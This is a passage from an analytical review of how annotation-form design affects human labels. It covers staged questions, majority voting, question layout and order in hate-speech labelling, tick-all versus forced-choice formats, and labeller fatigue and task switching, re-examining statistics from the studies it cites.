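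The published score for the staged scheme seems to leave these losses out. For the category "poor quality", staged workers had much higher precision and recall (0.58 and 0.69) than workers with related groups (0.41 and 0.39). If both had labelled the same passages, the staged workers would have made about 30% fewer mistakes, yet their accuracy was lower (74% against 93%). The two sets of scores must come from different passages, and the obvious explanation is that the staged scores cover only passages that passed the first stage.

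A rough correction multiplies the recall for each specific category by the first-stage recall of its heading and leaves precision unchanged. The average F1 for the specific categories then falls from 0.57 to about 0.39, below the scores for related groups (0.50) and the flat full list (0.46). This assumes that one worker decides whether a passage goes on to the second stage, as Stureborg and colleagues describe, and that passages with a specific concern are as easy to overlook as any others under the heading. Explicit complaints are probably easier to notice, so 0.39 may be too low. Still, the study does not establish that staged questions produce the most accurate complete set of labels.

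The first stage would lose fewer true cases if it were more lenient, since a passage stopped there never gets a second reading. Each unnecessary second reading would cost ten cents. If three workers read each passage in the first stage and one tick were enough to send it on, 85% of the true cases would get through, assuming the workers' misses were independent. They probably aren't, given the results of the repeated video passes, but even a partial gain would matter.

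Putting the opening question and its follow-ups on one screen may also encourage workers to answer "no" falsely, because they learn that "yes" brings more questions. According to Kern and colleagues, survey researchers have found that people give false answers to shorten a questionnaire. The vaccine workers showed no sign of this. When a single heading opened each reading, they found 77% of the true cases, but only a third of their "yes" answers were right. Answers this inaccurate are poor labels for the heading, though they work fairly well for choosing which passages to examine more closely.

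### How voting changes the ranking

Most projects combine several people's labels. When Stureborg and colleagues kept only the labels that at least two of the three workers ticked, every scheme improved and the gaps between schemes narrowed. The full list under headings scored highest, with an F1 of 0.70.

If each worker ticks a box with probability *p*, and they decide independently, at least two of three will tick it with probability

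3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

If each worker finds a true label 56% of the time, voting raises that to 59%, so it hardly changes recall. If each worker ticks a wrong label 2% of the time, voting cuts that to 0.12%. Because voting removes false ticks that only one person makes, it helps more with schemes that produce many of them.

Agreement was lowest among workers with the full list, at 0.29 both with and without headings. This may be one reason voting worked well for them. When people make different mistakes, a majority can outvote each one. When workers share a misunderstanding, they agree more, but voting helps less.

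The best scheme and voting rule depend on how a team will use the labels. When a label counted if any one worker ticked it, grouping related categories gave a recall of 0.92, the highest in the study. This would suit a team that wants to find every possible case for an expert to check. When all three workers had to agree, the flat full list gave a precision of 0.93, which would suit a team that wants labels it can use at once.

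The winning score of 0.70 is less reliable than it looks. A follow-up paper by Zhu, Stureborg and Dhingra (2024), *Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification of Online Vaccine Concerns*, breaks it down by category. The average again leaves out "Right to autonomy", and counting that category as zero lowers the score to 0.67. The average also includes four perfect scores for categories that appear to apply to only one or two passages each.

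Only 7 of the 27 people who started the training went on to produce those labels. Some of the others probably left because the work ran out, but some may have found the long form too hard, which would leave an unusually capable group. The 7 also earned five times as much per reading as workers in the five-reading schemes. The confidence intervals do not reflect any of this, because the researchers calculated them by resampling individual submissions, not workers, and seven other people might have produced quite different results.

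The correct labels have limits too, because the researchers who wrote them at first disagreed on 45% of the passages. They also designed their list of concerns so that crowd workers could agree on it. Stureborg and colleagues acknowledge that a hierarchy may help only if it is well designed, and that a much longer list might overwhelm workers who see it all at once.

### The missing single-question test

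None of the six schemes asked about one specific category at a time, so the study did not test whether people label text more accurately with a single question in mind. Such a scheme would have needed 19 readings of each passage, one for each specific category. At ten cents a reading, 10,000 passages would cost $19,000, compared with $1,000 for the full list, before any training costs.

Zhu and colleagues later ran that condition with several language models from 2023 in place of people, testing seven schemes on the same 200 passages. GPT-4's F1 ranged only from 74.2% to 78.7% across the schemes. It scored 78.7% with one category per request, 78.6% with staged groups and 77.1% with the full list under headings. The staged version used about an eighth as much input text as one category per request, because it skipped the details under any heading the model rejected.

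Staging worked less well with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, which scored 67.5% when it answered for all five groups and 59.7% when its own answers about the headings decided which groups it saw. This drop would be expected if the model often rejected headings that applied. However, a language model does not get bored or hurry through its fifteenth reading of a passage, so these results can't replace the missing evidence on human workers.

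### Later studies with people

Newer studies have used hierarchies with human labellers, but most measure only agreement. In *Crowdsourcing of Real-world Image Annotation via Visual Properties*, Diao and Giunchiglia (2026) had workers sort pictures into 12 kinds of bird, vehicle and musical instrument, with one label per picture. One version of the task gave workers only the names, a second arranged the names in a hierarchy, and a third replaced them with a series of questions about visible features. To reach "goldfinch", for example, a worker first confirms that the bird looks like a finch and then that it has a crimson face and yellow-and-black wings.

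| Version | Krippendorff's alpha | Minutes per 50 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 0.912 | 4.12 |
| Names in a hierarchy | 0.937 | 5.08 |
| Questions about features, in stages | 0.974 | 5.47 |

The hierarchy raised agreement a little and took 23% more time. The version with questions about features raised agreement more, but it also described each category in more detail, so clearer definitions may explain the gain. Pay was 50% higher in both versions with a hierarchy. The design works well when workers are unsure, because those who recognise a finch but can't tell which kind can keep the broader label "finch". A wrong "yes" is more serious, because the program then follows that branch and doesn't ask about the alternatives.

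Nobody can remember the hundreds of names in an *ImageNet*-style list, and asking in stages also solves this problem. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* (2024) used the staged questions of Deng and colleagues for this reason when it compared people with image-recognition programs.

For subjective categories, the broad question may be no easier than the specific one. For *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection*, Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues (2025) asked three people to label 355 propaganda tweets. Each person first chose one of three broad strategies, such as emotional appeals, and then one of 14 techniques. Many tweets used several techniques, and the labellers had to pick the most important. All three chose the same strategy for only 28% of the tweets and the same technique for 8%. Sahitaj and colleagues point out that agreement on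 the technique rose to 27% among tweets where all three had chosen the same strategy. Some of that increase is automatic, because each technique belongs to a single strategy and people who choose different strategies can't choose the same technique. The study had no version without the broad question, so it can't show whether the hierarchy helped.

In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), labellers also agreed least on the first question, which was whether a text contained any stigma. They then decided what kind it was. Agreement was 0.40 on the first question (Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance) and 0.82 and 0.89 on two sets of later labels. The later figures cover only the 19 texts in which every labeller had found stigma, and labellers can easily agree that a rare label is absent. Even so, a project with money for only a few second opinions would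 do best to get them on the first question, because it had the lowest agreement and the other questions depend on its answer.

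## Do the labels change when the same questions are laid out differently?

Adding a hierarchy changes which questions a labeller sees, but a simpler test keeps the questions the same and changes only their arrangement. Survey researchers have known for decades that small changes of this kind affect answers. As Kern and colleagues recount, people respond differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Opinion questions are more sensitive to such changes than factual ones, so layout is likely to affect labels for hate speech, which is partly a matter of opinion.

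### Five layouts for the same 3,000 tweets

Kern and colleagues took 3,000 English tweets from an older collection in which three people had judged each tweet. They chose tweets with varying levels of disagreement, and the earlier labellers had been unanimous on only 36% of them. Layout probably affects the labels more in this sample than it would for clear-cut tweets, because so many of the cases are borderline.

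The researchers recruited 917 people in the United States and randomly assigned each to one of five layouts. Everyone read the same tutorial and labelled up to 50 tweets. Each layout produced about 9,000 sets of answers, three per tweet.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| One screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Successive screens, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
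| Successive screens, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Two blocks of tweets, hate speech first | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Two blocks of tweets, offensive language first | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The one-screen form had the lowest rate for both categories, but some of the gaps are small enough to be chance. Because each person labelled about 50 tweets, a few people who find almost everything hateful can shift the total for a layout. The standard correction multiplies the variance by

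1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of labels per person and ρ is the share of the variation in labels that comes from differences between people. In a presentation of an earlier experiment, Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, put that share at 3%. With 50 labels per person, the variance is then 2.47 times as large as it would be if all the labels were independent. A gap between two layouts has to exceed roughly two percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

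By this rough standard, the one-screen form did produce fewer "offensive" labels than each of the other four layouts, by 2.8 to 7.4 points. It also produced clearly fewer "hate speech" labels than the two block layouts, but only 1.4 points fewer than the successive screens that began with offensive language, a difference that could be chance.

The two versions with successive screens also differ by 1.4 percentage points on hate speech. Kern and colleagues report this gap as highly significant (t = 5.93). But comparing the two percentages as if every label were independent gives a statistic of only about 2.1. Accounting for several labels per person would normally make it smaller still. The effect of question order on successive screens is therefore less certain than the published statistic suggests.

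### Why one screen might produce fewer labels

Kern and colleagues offer two explanations for the low rates. Hate speech came first in the list, so some labellers may have ticked it without considering the other category. Survey researchers call this satisficing, which means settling for the first answer that seems good enough. Alternatively, seeing the two categories side by side may have made people focus on the difference between them and treat them as an either/or choice. The researchers say they should have included a one-screen form with the options reversed to help estimate the effect of order.

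The tutorial may also have contributed. It defined offensive language as highly offensive language that "does not meet the requirements of hate speech", but then gave a tweet as an example of both. A labeller with both boxes in view could reasonably follow the definition and tick only "hate speech" for a racist insult. If the screen showed only the question of whether the tweet is offensive, the same labeller would be more likely to say yes.

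If any of the three explanations is right, the missing "offensive" labels should be mostly on tweets that the labeller marked as hate speech. The totals fit this, because labellers using the one-screen form marked offensive language about seven points less often than those using successive screens, but hate speech only one to three points less often. General carelessness would more likely have reduced both. Kern and colleagues have published the individual labels, so other researchers could check whether the missing ones follow this pattern.

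### When the first answer decides the next question

*Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier, simpler experiment on the same subject by the same group, in which 1,007 people labelled the same 20 tweets. Kern and colleagues quote the percentages below, except those in the last column. That column is the remainder, assuming no tweet could get both labels.

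| Form | Hate speech | Offensive language | Neither label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Two screens, hate speech first | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Two screens, offensive language first | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

In this experiment the one-screen form produced the most "offensive" labels. The effect of order is also puzzling. Putting offensive language first did not raise its share, which was 33.8% when it came first and 35.4% when it came second. Yet Kern and colleagues write that putting hate speech first raised its share and that "the converse was true" when the order was switched.

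According to Eckman and colleagues, the one-screen form allowed workers to choose only the category that fitted best. When hate speech came first, workers saw the question about offensive language only if they had answered "no". When offensive language came first, they saw the question about hate speech only if they had answered "yes". Each tweet could therefore be labelled as hate speech or offensive language, but not both. If the quoted percentages follow this coding, "offensive language" means "offensive but not hateful". In the version that began with offensive language, 73.1% of the first answers would then have been "yes", with 33.8% leading to a final label of offensive language and 39.3% to hate speech.

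This would also explain why using one screen did not reduce the number of "offensive" labels. Since the form accepted only one answer, annotators could not omit a second label by stopping after the first tick. The result is compatible with the later experiment, in which a tweet could have both labels.

In both two-screen versions, workers also gave more of the answers that ended the task. When a "yes" to hate speech ended it, the share of hate speech rose from 41.3% on one screen to 46.6%. When a "no" to offensive language ended it, the share of tweets with neither label rose from 18.7% to 26.9%. Some workers may have learned which answer was quicker, as people do in long surveys. Politely worded hatred could also explain some of the second increase, because a worker who does not find such a tweet offensive answers "no" and never sees the question about hate speech.

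The later experiment somewhat supports this interpretation. Labellers had to answer both questions whatever they said first, so no answer saved time. When the questions appeared on successive screens, their order changed the rate of hate speech labels by 1.4 points, compared with 7.3 in the earlier experiment. The two experiments used different selections of tweets, so the comparison is suggestive at best. A team that makes one question depend on the answer to another should still check whether one of the answers lets labellers finish sooner.

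### The tweets that came before

The order of the examples had a larger effect than the order of the questions. Eckman and colleagues showed some workers the less hateful tweets before a middle group of tweets, and others the more hateful tweets first. Workers labelled 51% of the middle tweets as hate speech after the milder ones, but only 33% after the harsher ones. This 18-point gap is more than twice the largest gap between layouts in the later study, but it comes from a small set of tweets, so its exact size may not carry over to other material.

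A moderately nasty tweet looks mild after several vicious ones, which psychologists call a contrast effect. Eckman and colleagues warn that deliberate ordering may backfire for this reason. Teams often want labellers to see the most likely cases first, and the second stage of a staged scheme similarly contains only examples that somebody has already flagged. Labellers who see only flagged tweets may hesitate to label any but the worst as hate speech. A random order would not remove the influence of neighbouring tweets, but it would stop that influence from pushing the labels for a whole group of tweets in one direction.

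Studies of why labellers disagree do not always account for such effects. *Who and What?* (2026) examines how a text's wording and labellers' characteristics affect labels for offensive and hateful language, and lists the labelling set-up and the order of examples among the influences it leaves out. Some of the variation that such a study attributes to people or texts could come from the labelling form.

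### Do different layouts produce different models?

Kern and colleagues next asked whether the differences mattered for models trained on the labels. They first compared each tweet's majority label across the layouts. For offensive language, the four layouts with separate questions agreed with one another at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70 to 0.74, while the one-screen form agreed with them at 0.63 to 0.66. For hate speech, every pair of layouts agreed less, at 0.48 to 0.60, and the lowest figures involved the block layout that began with offensive language.

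Some of this disagreement would remain if two groups of three people used the same form. The researchers did not run any layout twice to measure how much, so the one-screen form's shortfall on offensive language, about 0.08 on average, is more informative than the absolute level of agreement.

The researchers then trained BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters, separately on the labels from each layout. They used 2,250 tweets for training and the other 750 for testing. They repeated the training ten times for each layout and averaged the results to reduce the influence of chance. The scores below are for a combined test set with labels from all five layouts.

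Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on positive examples and its accuracy on negative examples. ROC-AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 on both.

| Layout of the training labels | Offensive, balanced accuracy | Offensive, ROC-AUC | Hate speech, balanced accuracy | Hate speech, ROC-AUC |
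|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 0.772 | 0.846 | 0.690 | 0.806 |
| Successive screens, hate speech first | 0.792 | 0.866 | 0.704 | 0.803 |
| Successive screens, offensive first | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.681 | 0.800 |
| Two blocks, hate speech first | 0.797 | 0.857 | 0.701 | 0.801 |
| Two blocks, offensive first | 0.794 | 0.863 | 0.696 | 0.794 |

Models trained on one-screen labels were the weakest at detecting offensive language, by both balanced accuracy and ROC-AUC. The lower rate of "offensive" labels cannot fully explain this. A model that has learned to label too few tweets "offensive" will have lower balanced accuracy, but it can still rank the tweets correctly, and ROC-AUC measures only the ranking.

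Kern and colleagues also write that one-screen labels gave the best performance for hate speech. Models trained on those labels had the highest ROC-AUC, but only by 0.003, and they ranked fourth out of five on balanced accuracy, so the claimed advantage is weak.

The researchers also tested each set of models on the labels from each layout separately. Models did not do best on labels from the layout they were trained on. For offensive language, the models trained on one-screen labels did worst on every test set, including the one-screen test set.

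The one-screen models still made distinctive predictions. On offensive language, the models trained on the other four layouts agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90, but with the one-screen models at only 0.68 to 0.75. The average gap of about 0.16 is twice the gap in the human majority labels. Training presumably averages out many accidental differences between annotators and preserves the consistent ones, which would make an effect of layout easier to see.

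These scores are now mainly of historical interest because BERT is tiny by current standards. A current model has already been trained on far more abusive language, so a few thousand new labels might change its classifications less. Or it might reproduce the labellers' habits more faithfully. The BERT results can't show which is more likely. The finding about people is more durable because it doesn't depend on the model trained on the labels.

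Kern and colleagues left open whether large language models are sensitive to layout when they do the labelling. The GPT-4 tests on vaccine passages suggest a modest effect, but they covered only one topic, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

### Should labellers have to answer every question?

In the later hate-speech experiment, only the one-screen form was tick-all, which could account for part of its shortfall.

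Tick-all forms probably produce fewer labels than separate yes-or-no questions about each option. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) cites survey research in which people given a tick-all list tended to choose the first plausible option and give little thought to the rest. Separate questions encourage them to consider every option. Kern and colleagues point to the same habit, citing the Pew Research Center's 2019 report *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*.

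Pavlovic and colleagues chose a forced-choice format for these reasons. They had 480 people look at images of digits, many of them ambiguous blends of two, and answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. The "unsure" button records which digit caused the doubt, which a single confidence score for the whole image would not. But Pavlovic and colleagues did not compare their form with a tick-all one. They also cite studies in which yes-or-no questions gave higher agreement and exposed more subtle flaws, but those studies compared the questions with rating scales, not tick-all forms.

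Some labellers do stop after one label. Pyatkin, Yung and colleagues (2023), in *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations*, studied how people classify the connection between two neighbouring sentences, such as cause or contrast. They cite earlier research in which crowd workers usually gave only one label per connection, even when the form allowed another. Many connections can be read in more than one way, at least in some texts. Trained annotators gave more than one label to 47% of 300 connections from Wikipedia. However, in another study that Pyatkin and colleagues cite, on the meanings of words, workers did add further labels.

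### A test in which forced answers did worse

Sigurdsson and colleagues compared the two formats directly on 100 videos, using their form with 26 questions per viewing.

| | Tick-all | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 63.3% | 55.7% |
| Precision | 88.8% | 84.6% |
| Minutes per clip | 1.6 | 2.2 |

Forced answers lowered both recall and precision, which suggests that workers paid less attention to the clip or made more mistakes with the form. If workers had only become more willing to say yes, recall would have risen and precision would have fallen, and more caution should have had the opposite effect. Sigurdsson and colleagues think the workers were already trying hard and the extra answers only confused them. They conclude that people do better to concentrate on the video and skim the questions.

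The size of the drop is uncertain. The 100 clips average 3.7 reference labels each, or about 370 in total, so a 7.6-point gap in recall is only about twice its standard error, even before accounting for each worker labelling several clips. The test gives good reason to doubt that forced answers improve a long form, but weaker evidence that they do serious harm.

### Choosing from a list of 28

*On Crowdsourcing Task Design for Discourse Relation Annotation* (Yung and Demberg, 2024) also compares a "forced-choice" method with an alternative, but uses the term differently. Workers had to connect two passages with a suitable word or phrase, such as "therefore" between "John missed the bus" and "He was late to work". In the original version, they typed any connecting word they liked and then, if it was ambiguous, picked a clearer one from a short list. In the forced-choice version, they picked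 one of 28 connecting words from the start. They didn't have to answer yes or no for each word, so the experiment tests the effect of seeing the whole list, not of having to answer every question.

The researchers relabelled about 6,500 pairs of passages, with roughly ten workers per pair. Each pair received an average of 6.3 different labels when workers used the list, up from 4.3 when they typed their own word, and the share of workers who chose the most popular label fell from 51% to 40%. Workers who typed their own word chose "conjunction" (the second passage simply adds to the first) and "result" twice as often as those who used the list. Half of the broader types of connection did not win the vote for any pair in the typed version, but all of them won at least once with the list.

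Part of the lower agreement could come from quality control, because the original project removed poor workers while it was running and the new one did not. But Yung and Demberg found that all 60 people who had labelled enough pairs with both methods to compare used a wider range of labels with the list. Seeing the list seems to have reminded people of connections they would not have thought of when typing their own word.

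### Why the results might differ

Yung and Demberg's result doesn't conflict with the video test. Both versions of the video form showed all 26 questions, so workers had the same reminders whether or not they had to answer every one. The video test is harder to reconcile with the survey research, but several differences between them could explain why their results differ.

The video form had 52 questions, and the correct answer to most of them was "no". Requiring workers to answer every question added 0.6 minutes, or about 0.7 seconds per question. Workers could hardly have reconsidered the clip in that time, so a forced "no" may be no more informative than an empty box, even though it looks like a considered answer in the data. On a form with four or five questions, more of the answers could be deliberate.

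Labellers also have to remember more when they label videos. A tweet stays in view while they answer, but they forget the details of a clip unless they replay it, and they may forget more the longer the form takes.

The tick-all workers in the video test had other reasons not to stop early. Their instructions told them to read every question and to tick a box if they had any doubt. The questions came in random order, so no activity always benefited from being at the top. The researchers also excluded workers whose speed, recall or number of ticks looked suspicious. Forced answers may therefore have had little satisficing left to prevent.

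The hate-speech experiment had no known correct labels to check the answers against. Separate questions produced more positive answers than one screen, but that is an improvement only if the extra answers are correct. In the video test, where the researchers could measure precision, the forced format lowered it. A good test of the two formats would use short and long lists on the same examples and compare the answers with expert-checked labels.

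### Is a layout effect an error?

Kern and colleagues offer two interpretations of their results. If every tweet has a correct label, the layout effect is a source of error. If the answers from different layouts are equally valid, researchers change the meaning of the category whenever they change the layout, which Kern and colleagues call "researcher-induced concept drift". A model trained on one-screen labels would then learn a slightly different but equally valid idea of offensive language.

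The study's own model results count against the second interpretation, at least for offensive language. If one-screen labellers had shared a distinct and consistent idea of what is offensive, a model trained on their labels should have predicted the rest of their labels better than models trained on labels from other layouts did, but it predicted them worse. We would expect this if some people ticked both boxes for a hateful tweet while others ticked only the first, since two very similar tweets would then get different labels depending on who saw them. The argument isn't conclusive, because BERT may have been too weak, or the training set too small, to pick up a subtle difference in meaning.

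It is also unclear which of those labellers made the mistake, because the tutorial supports both answers. Its definition of offensive language excludes hate speech, but its example allows the two together. In such a case the project has not decided what the category means, so labellers have to rely on the form for guidance. A clear rule, such as "always mark hate speech as offensive too", would make one of the answers wrong and probably reduce the difference in labels between layouts.

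The effect of neighbouring tweets is easier to judge, because a moderation team wants to know whether a post breaks a rule, and that should not depend on what the labeller read just before. If the same tweets are labelled hateful 51% of the time in one position and 33% in another, at least one figure is a poor measure of how people would judge each tweet if they saw it alone.

Two sentences can be connected in more than one correct way. In one of Yung and Demberg's examples, a speaker in the European Parliament reports that some members worry about interfering in a country's internal affairs, then calls the concern misplaced because Parliament has often commented on such matters. Workers who typed a connecting word mostly treated the second part as an addition, while those given the list mostly treated it as a reason. Both readings are possible, although reading it as a reason is more informative.

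Yung and Demberg conclude that both methods produce valid labels. The two methods gave the same winning label for only 42.5% of pairs, but they had at least one label in common for 71% when the researchers counted every label with more than 20% of the votes. This shows that the methods are compatible, but not that all the rarer labels are right. The researchers note that, in three examples, the labels from the English list match those from German, French and Czech versions of the texts. But workers in those languages also chose from a list, so a bias from the list could appear in all four languages. The researchers also say that real differences in interpretation are hard to tell from mistakes, and suggest dropping labels that get very few votes.

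A team that wants a single dependable label may therefore prefer the typed method because it produces higher agreement, while a team that wants to teach a model about rare connections will find the list more useful. For that purpose, low agreement is not a defect if the disagreements reflect real ambiguity.

### Mixing layouts and testing the form

Kern and colleagues suggest using more than one layout within a project, since none of their five was clearly the best. Pyatkin and colleagues likewise report benefits from combining two methods of labelling connections between sentences when training a model. Mixing layouts keeps a project from depending entirely on one form, but it doesn't remove the error. If half the hate-speech project's labels had come from the one-screen form and half from successive screens with hate speech first, the rate of offensive language would have been 55.2%. That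 figure is midway between the two forms' rates of 51.6% and 58.8%, and it could be wrong even if one of those rates is right.

Mixing forms is more useful when the team records which form produced each label. The team can then see which examples get different labels under different layouts and have an expert review them. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Position* that people who build AI systems should borrow more from survey research, where such checks are routine. In later advice on collecting labels, Eckman (2025) recommends keeping the form simple, testing the form and its instructions, and documenting everything.

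A useful test can be small if enough people take part. By the clustering formula above, a team that wants an 80% chance of detecting a seven-point gap between two layouts needs about 2,000 labels per layout, from around 40 people giving 50 labels each. The same number of labels from four people giving 500 each would be much less informative, because one unusually strict or lenient person could produce a seven-point gap.

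## Do labellers tire sooner under one scheme than the other?

People may call a labelling job tiring for different reasons, and these don't all count against the same scheme. A labeller who uses the holistic form to check 50 AI answers for the four faults in the rice example has to keep four definitions in mind as she reads. This is easy with four categories but much harder with 52, so the mental load counts against long holistic forms.

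A labeller's work may also get worse as the hours pass, which counts against whichever scheme keeps one person working longer. Reading every answer four times, once for each fault, takes her longer than using the single form. If four people check for one fault each, they all finish sooner.

Labellers can get bored within minutes, well before they tire. Boredom is mainly a problem for per-item schemes, because the labeller answers the same question again and again, usually with "no".

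Changing from one question to another takes effort too. If the four questions follow one another on successive screens, the question changes 199 times in 200 screens. If the labeller checks all 50 answers for one fault before starting on the next, it changes only three times. Switching therefore counts against the first per-item scheme and in favour of the second. It may also slow labellers using a holistic form, at least those who consider each line in turn.

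### Does the work get worse over time?

Henley and Piorkowski (2024), in *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data*, write that people begin to show signs of fatigue after an hour of labelling, but their experiment offers little support for this. Ten employees of a technology company labelled chatbot conversations for 50 minutes in total, 25 in a spreadsheet and 25 in a purpose-built tool. The paper gives no measure of tiredness or accuracy over time, and all ten completed more labels in the second block than in the first.

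The study is more useful on mental load. Both tools used the same categories, but the purpose-built one displayed the definitions, blocked invalid combinations and guided unsure users through yes-or-no questions. People reported a lower load with it and completed almost the same number of labels. They may have guessed it was the researchers' own tool and rated it kindly. Still, the result suggests a team can make a holistic form less demanding without splitting it up.

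A much larger study, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), found almost no decline across nine million labels and descriptions from crowd workers, some of whom spent weeks on the same task. In the task most like a per-item scheme, workers checked batches of 50 questions and answers about pictures. The 177 workers who completed at least 100 batches, or about five hours of work, agreed with the majority 88.1% of the time at the start and 89.0% at the end. On two writing tasks, accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

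These workers could stop whenever they liked, and the analysis left out anyone who quit before 100 batches, so it may have excluded people who tire easily. Hata and colleagues measured each person's progress from the first batch to the last, often across many separate days, so someone who got careless every evening and recovered by morning could look steady. The study is good evidence against a gradual decline over weeks among people who choose their own hours, but it can't rule out a decline within a session.

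### When agreement falls but speed does not explain it

Agreement did fall in a smaller project that used the same labellers throughout. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets and 0.60 in the seventh.

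Haste does not seem to explain the drop in agreement. The students did speed up, and the typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. But the largest increase in speed came between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement dropped most steeply, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and fifth batches, when the students were no longer getting much faster. They also spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on.

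Abdulmumin and colleagues looked for signs that the students had begun to label without paying attention. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, with a clear trend for two of the three students. The researchers treat this as a sign of reduced engagement.

Longer runs can also come from a change in the tweets. If labels follow one another at random, the average run length is

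1 ÷ (1 − Σ*p*²)

where each *p* is the share of one label and Σ*p*² is the sum of the squared shares. The final collection has 520 positive, 1,445 negative and 1,489 neutral tweets, which gives an average run of 1.62 with no fatigue at all. A batch with 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive tweets would give 1.85. To count as evidence of autopilot, runs have to be longer than the mix of labels in that batch would produce.

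The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labels came within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. The researchers suggest that people who work at the same time share a similar energy level and a similar idea of where the boundaries lie.

Some of the fall in agreement may have occurred because the students stopped talking to one another as they worked. All three labels came within a minute of one another for 901 tweets, and three people working separately at their own speed would rarely stay so close together. The students could not see one another's labels in the software, but they may have sat side by side and talked. The later batches also coincided with university deadlines. All the tweets went through the same form, so the study can't show whether a different scheme would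 have helped.

### Practice can hide tiredness

Labellers get better at a task while they get tired of it. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people check 30 dialogues for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, and describe the intentions and likely consequences in their own words. The labellers then worked through another 174 or 175 dialogues over two weeks and labelled the first 30 again.

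| | First time | Second time |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per dialogue | 6.56 | 5.86 |
| Agreement on techniques (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.319 | 0.327 |
| Reported workload | 50.8 | 60.6 |

Labellers worked 11% faster the second time they labelled the same dialogues, and agreement stayed about the same. Some of the extra speed may come from remembering the dialogues, but labellers also got faster during the two weeks in between, when every dialogue was new. A language model given 30 labelled dialogues as examples did slightly better with the second set of labels than with the first.

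Yet the labellers found that the work took more effort and was more frustrating. Markiewicz and colleagues think this is because learners become more aware of their own mistakes. Tiredness after four weeks would also produce these answers. Either way, a team that measured only speed and agreement would not have noticed that its labellers were finding the job harder.

### The cost of changing the question

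People usually do worse on a task when they have just switched from a different kind of task than when they repeat the same kind. Psychologists call this difference the switch cost. Yin, Chen and Sun (2014), in *Monetary Interventions in Crowdsourcing Task Switching*, say it probably arises because people have to shift their attention and recall the new rules while the old task still interferes. In one of their examples, workers look for one object in a set of pictures and then for another.

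In one experiment, 1,268 workers saw the names of colours printed in various colours and had to give either the colour of the print or the word itself. The task changed after every 4, 8, 16, 24 or 48 answers. Some workers could earn a bonus on certain answers if they were right within a second. The bonuses improved overall performance most when the task rarely changed, so extra pay seems unlikely to help much with a form that switches constantly. However, these two tasks interfere with each other unusually strongly, because the word "red" in blue print suggests both answers. Questions about padding and factual errors probably interfere less.

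Difallah, Demartini and Cudré-Mauroux (2016), in *Scheduling Human Intelligence Tasks in Multi-Tenant Crowd-Powered Systems*, tested more ordinary crowd work. They compared a schedule that alternated between types of task with schedules that gave workers 10 or 25 tasks of the same type in a row, and time per task differed significantly (p = 0.023). In a later test on a live crowdsourcing site, workers were again faster when they stayed with one type of task, but Difallah and colleagues call the difference minimal. Their tasks ranged from spell-checking paragraphs to classifying butterflies, so switching between two questions about the same text should slow workers less.

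Separate blocks avoid most changes of question but add changes of example. The labeller with 50 AI answers would move to a different answer 199 times in the block layout and only 49 times with successive screens. Cai, Iqbal and Teevan (2016), in *Chain Reactions*, found that the better order for small writing tasks depends on difficulty. People did simple tasks faster after a task of the same type, but found complex tasks less demanding after a task on the same content. By analogy, blocks should suit a quick check for swear words, and successive screens should suit several hard questions about one long answer.

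Time points the same way. With K categories, successive screens require K changes of question per example, while blocks require K − 1 extra readings. If a change costs *s* seconds and a reading takes L seconds, blocks are faster only when

K*s* > (K − 1)L

With four categories and an answer that takes 20 seconds to read, blocks would save time only if each change of question added more than 15 seconds. Blocks can still make sense for short examples, or when the labeller remembers enough to skim on later readings.

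### What a long run of "no" answers does

Rare categories make per-item work especially monotonous. If a fault occurs in 2% of AI answers, a labeller who looks for that fault alone should answer "no" 49 times, on average, for every "yes", and 36% of labellers (0.98⁵⁰) would find nothing to mark in a batch of 50. If all four faults are equally rare and independent, a labeller with the holistic form has something to tick in about one answer in 13, and only 2% of labellers would find nothing in the whole batch.

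There is little direct evidence on how boring labellers find this. Sigurdsson's workers enjoyed all the forms about equally, but their batches took only about two and a half minutes each. Psychologists have studied more closely how rarity affects accuracy, and two well-known findings predict opposite mistakes.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task like airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This is called the low-prevalence effect, and it happens because searchers who almost never find anything learn to give up sooner and say "no", which is nearly always right. A labeller looking for a rare category is therefore likely to have low recall.

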